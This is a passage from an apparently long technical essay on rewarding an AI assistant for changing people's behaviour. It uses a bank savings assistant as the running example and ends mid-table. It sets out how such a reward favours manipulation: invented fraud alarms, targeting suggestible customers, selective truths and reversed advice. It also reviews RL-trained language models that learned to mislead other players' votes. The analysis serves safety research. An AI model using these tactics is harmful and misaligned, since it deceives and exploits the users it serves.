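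A related problem occurs in methods that train a group of agents to behave differently from one another. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise some of these methods because their updates cause cycling. This is only an analogy for the savings assistant, since those agents are trained to differ from each other rather than to change a person.

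### Adding a task reward

Most designers would combine the influence reward with a reward for something they actually want. Let $u(a)$ be the task reward when the customer takes action $a$, and let $\beta$ be the weight on influence. With the no-contact baseline, an influencer with complete control maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\big[u(a)-\beta\ln q(a)\big]-\beta H(p).$$

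The sum on the right is an average of the actions' scores, $u(a)-\beta\ln q(a)$, and the entropy can only reduce the total. So the argument from the first case still applies, and the influencer does best by making the customer certain to take the action with the highest score. A mixture of actions always earns less than this, even if their scores are equal.

Suppose that keeping the plan is worth 1, switching funds is worth 0.5 and selling everything is worth 0. These are the scores at different weights:

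| Weight on influence, $\beta$ | Keep plan | Switch funds | Sell everything | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | Keep |
| 0.20 | 1.021 | 0.982 | 0.921 | Keep |
| 0.22 | 1.023 | 1.030 | 1.013 | Switch |
| 0.25 | 1.026 | 1.102 | 1.151 | Sell |

The choice that earns the most reward changes from keeping to switching at a $\beta$ of about 0.217, and from switching to selling at about 0.228. Below 0.217, the influence reward doesn't change which choice earns the most. Raising $\beta$ about 5% above that threshold moves the optimum from the best outcome for the customer to the worst.

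More generally, action $b$ overtakes a better but more common action $a$ when

$$\beta>\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{\ln q(a)-\ln q(b)}.$$

Unfortunately, the less likely a customer is to make a bad decision on their own, the less weight on influence it takes for that decision to earn the assistant the most reward. If a customer left alone sold with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, selling would start to earn the assistant more reward than keeping at a $\beta$ of about 0.11 instead of 0.222.

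A designer could stay below the threshold, but calculating it requires knowing how much each choice is worth to the customer. The bank wanted an influence reward partly because it couldn't measure that. Jaques and colleagues avoided this difficulty because they could try many weights and count the apples each group collected. Their best weights ranged from 0.146 to 4.825 across versions and games. These weights can't be compared directly with the savings assistant's thresholds, because the games used a different baseline and a task reward in apples, but the range suggests that no single weight suits every setting.

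### Why a KL penalty does the opposite

KL divergence is common in language-model training, and people who know it from there may assume that it makes an agent cautious. In training from human feedback, a model earns a reward for responses that people are likely to prefer and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of itself:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

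*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that training on problems with checkable answers can use the same objective with a different source of reward.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. It takes the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, and sets the result to zero. This gives $\ln\pi(y)=\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta+c$, where $c$ is the same for all responses, and therefore

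$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The model starts from its old distribution and shifts probability towards better responses. In the savings example with $\beta=0.25$, the best distribution is about 98.6% keeping, 1.3% switching and 0.02% selling. With an influence reward of the same weight and the same task reward, the best outcome is selling with 100% probability.

Applying the same calculus to the influence reward gives the worst distribution the influencer could produce, because changing the sign turns the objective's peak into its lowest point. This distribution is proportional to $q(a)e^{-u(a)/\beta}$, which in this example is (0.426, 0.315, 0.259), with a score of 0.813. The best distributions are at the corners, where one action is certain.

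*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the KL penalty as penalising the model for making responses more likely when they were unlikely under the reference policy. An influence reward instead rewards this kind of change. Cohen and colleagues value the KL penalty because it keeps very bad outcomes unlikely if they were already unlikely under the reference policy. An influence reward removes this protection from the target's behaviour.

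A divergence that works well as a penalty can work badly as a reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence as a penalty because it rises faster than KL when an agent does things that the reference policy would rarely do. As an influence reward, it would favour rare choices even more strongly than KL does, giving a reward of 0.11 for making keeping certain, 10.1 for switching and 99 for selling.

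Cohen and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail when the reference policy is a learned imitation of trusted people. In a new situation, the imitation can't rule out actions that those people would never take, so an agent can take them without incurring a large penalty. The penalty in language-model training also applies to what the model writes, while the influence reward depends on what someone else does afterwards. An assistant trained with both could keep its style very close to the reference policy and still learn which ordinary-sounding messages make customers sell.

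### When influence is limited

A real influencer's power depends on the person and the choice. To illustrate this, suppose the assistant's strongest message multiplies a customer's odds of selling by ten, where the odds are the probability of selling divided by the probability of not selling. Measured against no contact, this message earns different amounts from different customers:

| Chance of selling without contact | Chance after the message | Reward in nats |
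|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.125 |
| 20% | 71% | 0.615 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.389 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.069 |

The AI earns the most reward from a customer who is already wavering, with about a 17% chance of selling before the message. A customer with a 1% chance still rarely sells after the message, and one with a 90% chance would probably have sold anyway. If the AI had complete control over what customers did, it would instead earn the most from the customer least likely to sell.

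How easily a person changes their mind can affect the reward even more. If the same message multiplied one customer's odds by 100, it would raise their chance of selling from 1% to about 50% and earn the assistant 1.63 nats, 13 times the reward from the less suggestible customer in the first row. An assistant that can choose whom to contact therefore has a reason to look for suggestible people. Whether it manipulates them depends on how it changes their minds.

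The same applies to choices. If the assistant can raise the chance of either switching or selling by 20 percentage points, selling earns more. But if the customer is open to switching and strongly resists selling, so that the assistant can raise the chance of switching by 40 points and of selling by only 10, switching earns 0.536 nats and selling earns 0.170.

The assistant is more selective about whom it contacts when sending a message lowers its task reward. If each message reduces that reward by the equivalent of 0.2 nats, the assistant loses by contacting the customers in the first and last rows of the table above and gains by contacting the two in the middle. The reduction can therefore protect people who are hard to influence while still leaving the assistant an incentive to influence others.

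Resistance reduces the reward only if it makes people less responsive. In the games with messages, listeners could ignore a speaker that didn't help them, and the assistant likewise earns no reward from a customer who stops reading its messages. But a customer who does the opposite of what the assistant recommends is as easy to influence as an obedient one, because the assistant can make them sell by recommending that they keep the plan.

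People may also become more resistant over time, so that each reversal would earn less. If every reversal earned half as much as the one before, the total could never exceed 3.52 nats. The assistant might then earn more by spacing out its attempts so that customers regain their trust, or by moving on to new customers.

### Large changes that don't matter and small ones that do

How much someone's choices change is a poor guide to what happens to them. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a program that doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on reducing the cost of insulin. At each step, the trained policy differs only a little from the original one: it is more likely to give slightly less insulin. Over time, these small differences take the patient's typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

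They also prove that for almost any penalty based on the divergence between action distributions, there is an environment in which a new policy scores better than the original on the penalised objective but does worse at the real task. In their proof, the agent has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one that it can never leave, and the new policy doubles that chance. If the chance is small enough, doubling it produces almost no divergence, but over a long enough future the agent still spends much more time in the bad state.

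These policies belong to programs, but the same arithmetic applies to a person. Suppose the customer can't reverse a decision to sell everything, because the old plan is closed to new savers. Raising the monthly chance of selling from 1% to 2%, and lowering the chance of keeping the plan by the same amount, gives a divergence of 0.004 nats. It also raises the chance of selling within five years from 45% to 70%.

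Now suppose the assistant persuades the customer to check their balance in the app instead of on the website, raising the probability of using the app from 1% to 99%. This earns 4.503 nats, more than 1,000 times as much, but makes no difference to the customer's finances. In three of the four states in the proof by Laidlaw and colleagues, both actions lead back to the same state and bring the same reward, and the original policy always takes the first action. Switching to the second would make the divergence infinite but have no consequences.

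This makes the incentive less predictable than the savings example suggests. If people have harmless habits that are easy to change, an influencer may earn most of its reward from changing those and never change anything important. But a designer can't rely on this, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a habit is harmless.

One alternative is to compare occupancy measures, which record how often an agent reaches each state or takes each action there. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier workshop paper on the same idea, argues that comparing actions misses the disproportionate effect some actions have on an agent's state. In the insulin simulator, the best penalty based on the KL divergence between actions produced a median score of −73,400, slightly worse than the original policy's −72,600. The best penalty based on occupancy measures, which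 used the chi-squared divergence, produced a median of −47,600.

These results are for penalties, which discourage large changes in what happens. An influence reward based on occupancy measures would encourage such changes, so the savings assistant would now earn much more for a sale that permanently changed the customer's finances. Measuring consequences also doesn't make it easy to tell good changes from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests, in four small grid environments, whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and a policy that exploits the flawed reward. In many cases no weight does, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also rules out the real improvement.

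## When the rewarded influence is manipulation

A customer keeps their money in a fund each month with probability 0.9 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. Regulators then accuse the fund's manager of fraud. The assistant tells the customer about the accusation, and the probabilities reverse to (0.1, 0.9). A second customer starts with the same probabilities, but their fund is sound. The assistant sends them the same message with only the fund's name changed, the customer believes it, and the probabilities reverse again. If the reward is the KL divergence from what the customer would do without contact, the assistant earns 1.758 nats in both cases.

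Most people would call the true message a warning and the false one manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

The incentive is the same for both messages. Here, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. For most systems, showing that influencing people does this takes some argument. A recommender system, for example, might earn more reward by making its users more predictable, because that can help keep them engaged. An influence reward needs no such argument, because it directly rewards the system for changing what people do.

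Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to exclude accidents, such as a program sending a harmful message once while trying things at random. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but one suggestion is to change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. If customers stopped reacting to fraud alarms and the assistant switched to another kind of alarm that worked, that would look like planning. But the assistant could intend both messages in this sense, since both serve the same objective.

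Covertness does separate the two messages, at least partly. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. The first customer knows what the assistant is telling them and why it matters, while the second doesn't know that the accusation is false. But neither customer might know that the assistant gets more reward the more their behavior changes, and it is unclear how much a person has to know before influence stops being covert. Asking people doesn't settle this, because they may misunderstand how the system works or tend to answer yes.

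The two cases differ most clearly in whether the customer is harmed. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. The false alarm harms the second customer, and the true warning helps the first. The no-contact baseline also compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but it leaves out how well off the person is.

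Manipulation isn't always harmful, though. If an invented deadline makes somebody start a pension they badly needed, they may be better off. Some researchers avoid judging whether influence is harmful by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, an influence reward rewards only manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this is too broad. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only because it changes what students believe, and a student can reasonably ask for that change.

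### The argument in four premises

The argument that an influence reward encourages manipulation has four premises:

1. The reward rises with the size of the change in a person's behaviour.
2. The reward doesn't depend on how the change comes about.
3. For some people and choices, a manipulative message produces more change than any honest one, or the same change at a lower cost.
4. Training can find such messages.

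If all four are true, training will favour manipulation in those cases. This is a weaker conclusion than that the assistant will manipulate everyone.

With KL divergence, more change earns more reward if the baseline is fixed and the person keeps changing in the same direction. This can fail with the marginal baseline, where a false alarm that the assistant sends every month earns no reward. A large enough task reward can also outweigh the gain from influence.

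Within a single month, the method of influence does not affect the reward, because the formula contains only the two distributions. Over a longer period, the method can affect the reward indirectly. A customer who discovers that the fraud accusation was false may stop listening, and the assistant then loses later rewards. The most serious objection to the argument depends on this indirect effect.

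Whether manipulation produces more change than honesty depends on the facts and on the person. An assistant that can send any message has at least as much potential influence as one limited to honest messages, because it can send those too. It has more only if some manipulative message would change the person's behavior more than any honest one. For the customer whose fund is in trouble, a lie may add nothing, because the truth is already alarming. For the customer with a sound fund, suppose the most worrying true statement is that fees rose slightly, and hearing it lowers the probability of keeping the money from 0.90 to 0.85. The assistant's reward would be 0.012 nats for saying so, compared with 1.758 nats for inventing a fraud. The incentive to deceive is therefore strongest when the customer is already making a good choice, because the truth gives them little reason to change it.

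The most effective message can be true. As Carroll and colleagues point out, you could discourage somebody from boarding a plane by telling them about real crashes. Similarly, the assistant could send a customer accurate descriptions of every fund that collapsed in the past 20 years. Manipulation can also be easier than honesty, since inventing a problem in a fund's accounts takes less work than finding a real one.

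A longer planning horizon gives the assistant more ways to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which can't make someone addicted in a single step but might do so over many. An assistant that plans for a year could make a customer anxious over several months and then exploit the anxiety.

The last premise is that training can find these messages. Suppose the assistant initially invents a fraud in one conversation out of 10,000. In 1,000 training conversations, there is a 90% chance that the message never appears, so there is nothing to reinforce. In 100,000 conversations, it appears about ten times, and each success makes it more likely. A language model has already seen plenty of examples of manipulation in the novels and websites in its training data, so it doesn't have to discover it from scratch. But training can still miss a high-reward strategy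 if there is too little data, the model has too little capacity, or the policy is already good enough that small changes don't improve it.

The first two premises follow from the formula, with the qualifications above. The other two depend on the people and the training, so we can't establish them from KL divergence alone.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent has a reason to control. It has nodes for the agent's decisions, variables in the world and the utility the agent is trained to increase, with arrows from causes to effects. For the savings assistant, arrows run from the message to the customer's beliefs, from those beliefs to the customer's action distribution, and from that distribution to the reward. The customer's circumstances also affect their beliefs and actions.

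An agent can have an instrumental control incentive, a term from *Agent Incentives* (2021), over any variable that lies on a path from its decision to its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains informally that the agent has this incentive if its choice would still matter to its utility when it could influence that variable independently of everything else the decision affects.

The savings assistant meets this test because its reward is calculated from the customer's behaviour. If the bank instead rewarded it only for accuracy, judged by an auditor who never saw the customer's response, its messages would still affect customers. But no path would run from the messages through the customer to the reward, so the assistant would have no instrumental reason to change what the customer does.

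The diagram has to include every relevant causal link. *Agent Incentives* compares two diagrams of the same situation, one of which leaves out an arrow from a variable to the agent's utility. The agent has the incentive in both cases, but only the complete diagram shows it. A bank could make this mistake by drawing a one-month diagram that leaves out the effect of this month's trust on next month's response. It would then miss the assistant's incentive to build up trust now and use it later.

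The true warning and the false alarm follow the same path in the diagram, so a control incentive alone can't distinguish them. In *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2021) added the target's own reward to the diagram and defined an agent as having a manipulation incentive if it has a control incentive over the target's decision and can affect the target's reward. Both messages still meet this definition, because both affect the customer's finances.

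A later version, *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), counts influence as manipulation only if it leaves the target with lower utility. If it leaves the target better off, Ward calls it a cooperation incentive. Under this definition, the false alarm is manipulation and the true warning is cooperation. An influence reward guarantees that the assistant gains by changing the customer's actions, but it doesn't determine which of the two incentives results. The same assistant can have a manipulation incentive with one customer and a cooperation incentive with another.

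Ward's definition of manipulation depends on the outcome for the target, while the working definition used so far depends on the method. The invented deadline that makes somebody start a pension is manipulation under the working definition because it is deceptive, but not under Ward's, because the person ends up better off. An honest competitor who wins a customer from a rival shop counts as manipulating the rival under Ward's definition if the rival changes its prices in response and earns less, but not under the working definition. Ward's definition is useful for finding conflicts of interest in a diagram, but it doesn't fully capture what people mean by manipulation.

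Ward also proved that manipulation can hide what the target wants. If a manipulator can make any target behave in any way, and doesn't care which targets end up with which behaviour, an observer learns nothing about a target's preferences from the target's behaviour. The same problem arises if the observer doesn't know whether manipulation took place. This matters for the bank, which might otherwise treat a customer's continued use of the new fund as evidence that the advice was good.

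An AI with an incentive to manipulate people won't necessarily do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* distinguishes incentive, which concerns what an optimal policy could gain by controlling a variable, from intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. A poorly trained assistant may never lie despite having an incentive to, and another may copy manipulative language from its training data even when this doesn't increase its reward.

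### When the listener can ignore the message

The best reason to doubt that an influence reward leads to manipulation comes from Jaques and colleagues. They argued that a listener that is free to ignore messages, and learns only from its own task reward, should respond only to useful ones. They also found a correlation between being open to influence and collecting apples, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it.

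Unlike a salesperson on commission, an agent rewarded only for influence has no particular choice to push people toward. With the marginal baseline, it can earn as much from an accurate signal as from a misleading one. It does need listeners who respond, and if they respond only to speakers who help them, being helpful is a good way to earn the reward.

This requires a listener that learns from the results. In the games, a listener that followed a bad message collected fewer apples and soon became less likely to follow similar messages. People also learn from experience, but they start with habits they acquired elsewhere. A customer may trust the assistant's first message because the bank's human advisers were honest for 20 years, and the assistant can exploit that trust.

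It also requires repeated contact, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose an honest assistant earns 0.05 nats a month from a customer, while a false alarm earns 1.758 nats but makes the customer ignore all later messages. Without discounting, the assistant earns more by being honest only if the relationship lasts at least 36 months. If the customer leaves or the bank replaces the assistant after a year, the false alarm earns more.

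Finally, the listener has to be able to detect the lie. If the customer has only a 10% chance of discovering each false alarm, and the alarms work equally well until then, the assistant can expect to send ten and earn about 17.6 nats. An honest assistant would need more than 29 years to earn as much. Some false messages will also look correct by luck. If the market falls in one month out of three, a crash warning sent at random will seem right a third of the time. And a customer who checks every statement will find nothing wrong if the assistant misleads them with a selection of true statements.

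Jaques and colleagues also cite an older theoretical result that how much information speakers communicate depends on how much their interests overlap with their listeners'. With a no-contact baseline, the assistant's interests can diverge from the customer's even if nobody pays the assistant to sell anything, because moving the customer to a rare choice earns a larger reward.

### Steering a rational listener

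A perfectly rational listener who knows how the speaker chooses its messages will do at least as well on average as if it ignored them, but the messages may not help it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an economics paper, shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge believes a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge gains 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so without evidence the judge always acquits and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor gains 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

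An investigation that revealed everything would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge is indifferent between the verdicts and, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, convicts. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them.

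The conviction rate rises from 0% to 60%, even though the judge reasons correctly and the prosecutor tells no lies. Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence requires only that the judge's beliefs still average 30%. They do, because the judge's belief is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the rest. The judge is right in 70% of cases, as often as without any evidence, but 30 of every 100 defendants are now wrongly convicted. So a rational listener can change their behaviour a lot and gain nothing from it, while other people lose a great deal.

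The last column of the table gives the expected influence reward for each investigation, using the marginal baseline. Here, this expected reward is the mutual information between the evidence and the verdict.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts | Expected reward in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0.611 |
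| Points to guilt for 20 innocent people | 50 | 20 | 80 | 0.693 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 70 | 0.673 |

With a 30% chance of guilt, an investigator rewarded for influence would do best by making the two verdicts equally common. The judge would then reach the right verdict at most 80% of the time. Withholding part of the truth in this way gets the investigator modestly more reward than revealing all of it. The difference would disappear if half of all defendants were guilty, because the complete truth would then lead to equal numbers of convictions and acquittals.

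The judge's scepticism still offers some protection. If only one defendant in 100 were guilty, no honestly reported investigation could get more than two of the 100 convicted. A judge who didn't know how the prosecutor selected the evidence, and believed every accusation, would have no such protection. A bank customer reading the assistant's messages is probably closer to the second judge, since customers rarely know what the assistant left out.

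The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes in advance. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors chose their investigations to win as many convictions as possible, the true rate of guilt is 20%, because only half of those convicted were guilty. If the court had complete evidence, the rate is 40%. Past behaviour therefore leaves some uncertainty about how to steer someone, although an assistant may be able to reduce it by testing many messages on the same customer.

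### When distrust is useful

A listener can be easy to influence without trusting the speaker. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot and a human searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans for danger and recommends whether the human should wear protective gear. The gear takes time to put on, but going without it is dangerous if there is a threat. The robot's reward depends on the human's health and the time taken, so influencing the human is only a means of protecting their health and saving time.

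In the simulation, a person's trust in the robot rises when its advice turns out to be right and falls faster when the advice is wrong. The researchers compared two assumptions about how people with low trust behave. In the disuse model, these people ignore the robot and rely on their own judgement. In the reverse psychology model, they tend to do the opposite of what it recommends.

Under reverse psychology, the robot's best policy with a distrustful human was to recommend the opposite of what it wanted the human to do. Very low trust was almost as useful as very high trust, because the robot could predict the human's response in either case. Intermediate trust was the least useful. Mistakes changed trust faster than successes did, so when trust was near the middle, the robot sometimes did best by giving bad advice to make the human reliably distrustful.

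This manipulation disappeared in the disuse model. That supports part of Jaques and colleagues' argument, because a listener who ignores an untrustworthy speaker removes the speaker's reason to be untrustworthy. But the listener has to ignore the speaker, not just do the opposite of what the speaker says.

Guo and colleagues then added a trust-seeking reward, a bonus for correct advice that was larger at earlier sites. When several sites remained, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, even if the human's trust was slightly below the midpoint. At the last site, it still reversed its advice to a distrustful human, because there was no later cooperation to protect. The bonus therefore corrected the manipulation when the robot and human kept working together, but not in a single encounter, a case that also worried Jaques and colleagues.

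The correction lowered the average score when people started out distrustful and actually used reverse psychology. With an initial trust of 0.33 and a less accurate robot, the average over 10,000 simulated missions fell from −791 to −842, while final trust rose from 0.24 to 0.35. With an initial trust of 0.67, the scores hardly changed.

No humans took part, so the study shows what follows from each assumption, not how people behave. It also shows that a helpful goal can lead to manipulation, since the reversed advice was meant to get the human to choose the safer or faster option. An influence reward would give the robot the same incentive to favor a predictable human, but would not account for the human's health.

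### Counsel and manipulation

A designer might try to keep the influence reward but exclude manipulation from it. That would require a definition of manipulation that a capable AI couldn't exploit. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that nobody has such a definition and that one may not exist.

Byrnes starts from the fact that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence. Both good advice and brainwashing can change what someone wants. He thinks people tell them apart by asking whose free will an action ultimately came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the result to Bob. But this intuition depends on free will having no earlier causes, whereas a person's decisions depend on their biology, their situation and what others have told them. The better an AI can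 predict how each of these affects someone, the harder it is to say which decisions are that person's own.

Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they approve of an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. Someone who is good at changing other people's desires usually thinks of it as inspiration or leadership. Byrnes worries that an AI could likewise gradually shift people's values towards its own goals while classing everything it does as helpful advice.

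Byrnes then reviews the formal proposals. One, from the AI safety researcher Max Harms, compares a person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing, and penalises any difference. This is close to an influence reward with a no-contact baseline and the sign reversed, except that it measures values instead of actions. Harms regards it as a stopgap because it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. Another proposal compares the person's new values with the ones they would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes considers this more promising, but he doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

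A third idea is to have the AI provide information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes objects that it is hard to explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and a change in understanding often changes what people want. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that the AI could try to make people understand the evidence without trying to change their final conclusion. An influence reward instead gives the AI credit for changing what people do, whether or not they understand why.

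Harms replied that Byrnes had made the stopgap sound worse than it is, because it restricts an AI's influence on what people ultimately value, not on their plans. An AI could still tell you that a shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell you intense stories about pigs suffering to change how much you care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his criticism, but said the distinction was too abstract for him to build into the kind of AI he studies, which is modelled on the human brain. The distinction also isn't enough to prevent deception. The false fraud alarm changes a customer's plan but not their values, so a designer would need a separate rule about honesty.

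Others argued that an exact definition isn't necessary, because people can judge the difficult cases themselves. A user could tell an AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to ask about borderline cases. But the AI can also influence the user's standards. A commenter imagined an AI that loves pink ponies and only uses methods that its user, at the time, doesn't consider manipulative. The user might end up wanting a world full of ponies and see nothing wrong with how they came to want it, even though they would have objected if they had seen the whole process in advance.

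Another reply proposed judging whether a change is legitimate by the person's own current standards for how their opinions should develop. For example, many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept that way of acquiring a desire. Byrnes agreed that this was a better description of what people care about, but not an exact definition.

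A commenter also argued that a definition of manipulation must exist. A general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and this would fail if the part working on one subproblem kept taking over the others. On this view, any capable mind must already contain some rule against its parts manipulating each other. Byrnes answered that human minds aren't divided so neatly, and that people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a smaller one. The commenter replied that people often do lose sight of the larger goal. Even if the argument is right, we would still have to work out what the rule is.

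A last proposal tests whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that leads everyone to the same conclusion, whatever they were like beforehand, is probably manipulating them, because real advice should lead people with different needs to different choices. This test would catch an assistant that sells the same fund to every customer. But it would miss an assistant that has complete control and whose influence is measured against a no-contact baseline. That assistant would make savers spend and spenders save, so its results would depend entirely on the customer. The commenter who suggested the test recognised a similar problem with an AI that pushes people away from whatever they prefer, and said that dependence on the listener needed a better definition.

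## Evidence from language models and people

The manipulation argument assumes that a manipulative message sometimes changes behaviour more than an honest one, and that training can find such messages. Both assumptions are empirical. The most direct test would be to reward an AI for the KL divergence of real people's choices from a baseline, then examine how it had learned to influence them. None of the experiments described here did that. In the closest ones, researchers rewarded an AI for moving somebody's behaviour in a particular direction. Other researchers trained an AI on people's approval, or measured how persuasive an AI was without training it to influence anyone.

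### Language models that learned to move votes

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained language models on party games with secret roles. In Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly wolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. A model earned a reward when the other players' later votes, accusations or approvals moved in the direction it intended:

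$$R_{\mathrm{inf}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(i,t)\in\mathcal{E}}m\big(u_{i,t},\,A_{-i,t+1},\,z\big)$$

$\tau$ is a complete game and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of messages that count. For each message, $u_{i,t}$ is the effect that player $i$ intended, $A_{-i,t+1}$ is what the other players did next, and $z$ is the list of secret roles. The function $m$ measures how far the other players moved towards the intended result, and it differs between games.

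In one experiment, the trained model played the Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. It had to choose another player and get the rest to vote for that player instead of the Werewolf. The task therefore rewards deceiving the group about who is guilty.

The researchers tried this with five fairly small models and compared the first 20 training steps with the last 20. Votes went to the Minion's chosen player more often in the last 20 steps for all five models, with gains ranging from 2.1% for Qwen3-4B to 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B (these appear to be percentage points). Four separate runs with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave gains of 7.0% to 26.3%.

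A Minion could earn some of this reward without influencing anyone, by choosing a player whom the others already suspected. The votes against the Werewolf are better evidence of influence. With DeepSeek-7B as the Minion, the share of other players who didn't vote for the Werewolf rose by 36.5%, and the win rate of the Werewolf's team rose by 48.0%. The other players' models stayed fixed during training, so the change most likely came from what the Minion said.

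A second experiment, in the game Avalon, measured influence more directly. The other players voted on whether to approve a proposed team, read a message from the trained model, and voted again, so the first vote served as a no-contact baseline. The model's reward depended mainly on whether the second vote came out as intended, with an additional reward for votes that had moved that way. The rate at which the group reached the intended decision rose for all five models, by between 10.6% and 21.3%.

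When Zhang and colleagues rewarded models only for winning, training was much less reliable. In the standard form of Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 but ended at around 0.38. A win depends on luck and on many messages and votes, so a model learns little from it about which message helped. A KL influence reward would give feedback after each response, much like the reward for moving votes. The experiments support the premise that training can find influential messages, at least when the targets are other language models.

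They are weaker evidence about which methods training favours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a message might work through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a quirk of the model that reads it. Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer messages as it learned to move votes, but length doesn't explain all of the gains, because DeepSeek-7B got better at swaying team approvals while writing shorter messages. The Minion had a deceptive aim, but we don't know how often it achieved that aim by lying.

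The researchers also trained models to play whole games on the honest side. They rewarded the models for influence and for correctly identifying the secret roles, and penalized them for illegally revealing private information. In nine-player Werewolf, the honest side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against nine models playing the wolves, most of them new to the trained model, it won 72% to 96% of games. However, the same trained model controlled every honest player, so many of the players who followed its lead were copies of itself. This makes the results weak evidence that it could influence other players.

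A test without training shows why influence needs to be combined with accurate beliefs. Zhang and colleagues asked models to plan their influence on others, write down their beliefs about the secret roles, or do both. On the honest side, Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% when it wrote down its beliefs, 34% when it did both, and 12% when it only planned its influence. The researchers suggest that better coordination can strengthen a mistaken suspicion. However, the other four models did better with influence planning alone, some only slightly.

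The paper shows some signs of being unfinished. Zhang and colleagues call one curve from a separate experiment on identifying roles a placeholder. They also report that human evaluators preferred the trained models' games, but one of their checks implies that an AI model supplied some of the ratings.

### Rewarding movement towards the truth

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an influence reward to make a group's discussions more accurate. They built a text version of Among Us, in which a hidden imposter kills the other players, called crewmates. When a crewmate finds a body, everyone discusses who might be responsible, then votes to eject someone. Before the discussion and after each message, the program checked whom each crewmate would vote for. A crewmate earned a reward for messages that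 made the other crewmates more certain of the imposter's true identity.

The crewmates also learned to listen by predicting who the imposter was after each message. This gave them a reason to disregard misleading messages, a protection similar to the one listeners had in the Cleanup and Harvest experiments. With both kinds of training, crewmates won about twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models over four times their size. They learned to accuse suspects directly and support their accusations with evidence.

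This reward and the Minion's reward both depend on which way the listener moves, whereas a KL influence reward doesn't. Suppose a crewmate considers four players equally likely to be the imposter. One message raises the probability for the real imposter to 0.7, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. Another message does the same for an innocent player. These are illustrative numbers:

| Message | Change for the real imposter | Change for the innocent player | KL divergence from the old beliefs |
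|---|---|---|---|
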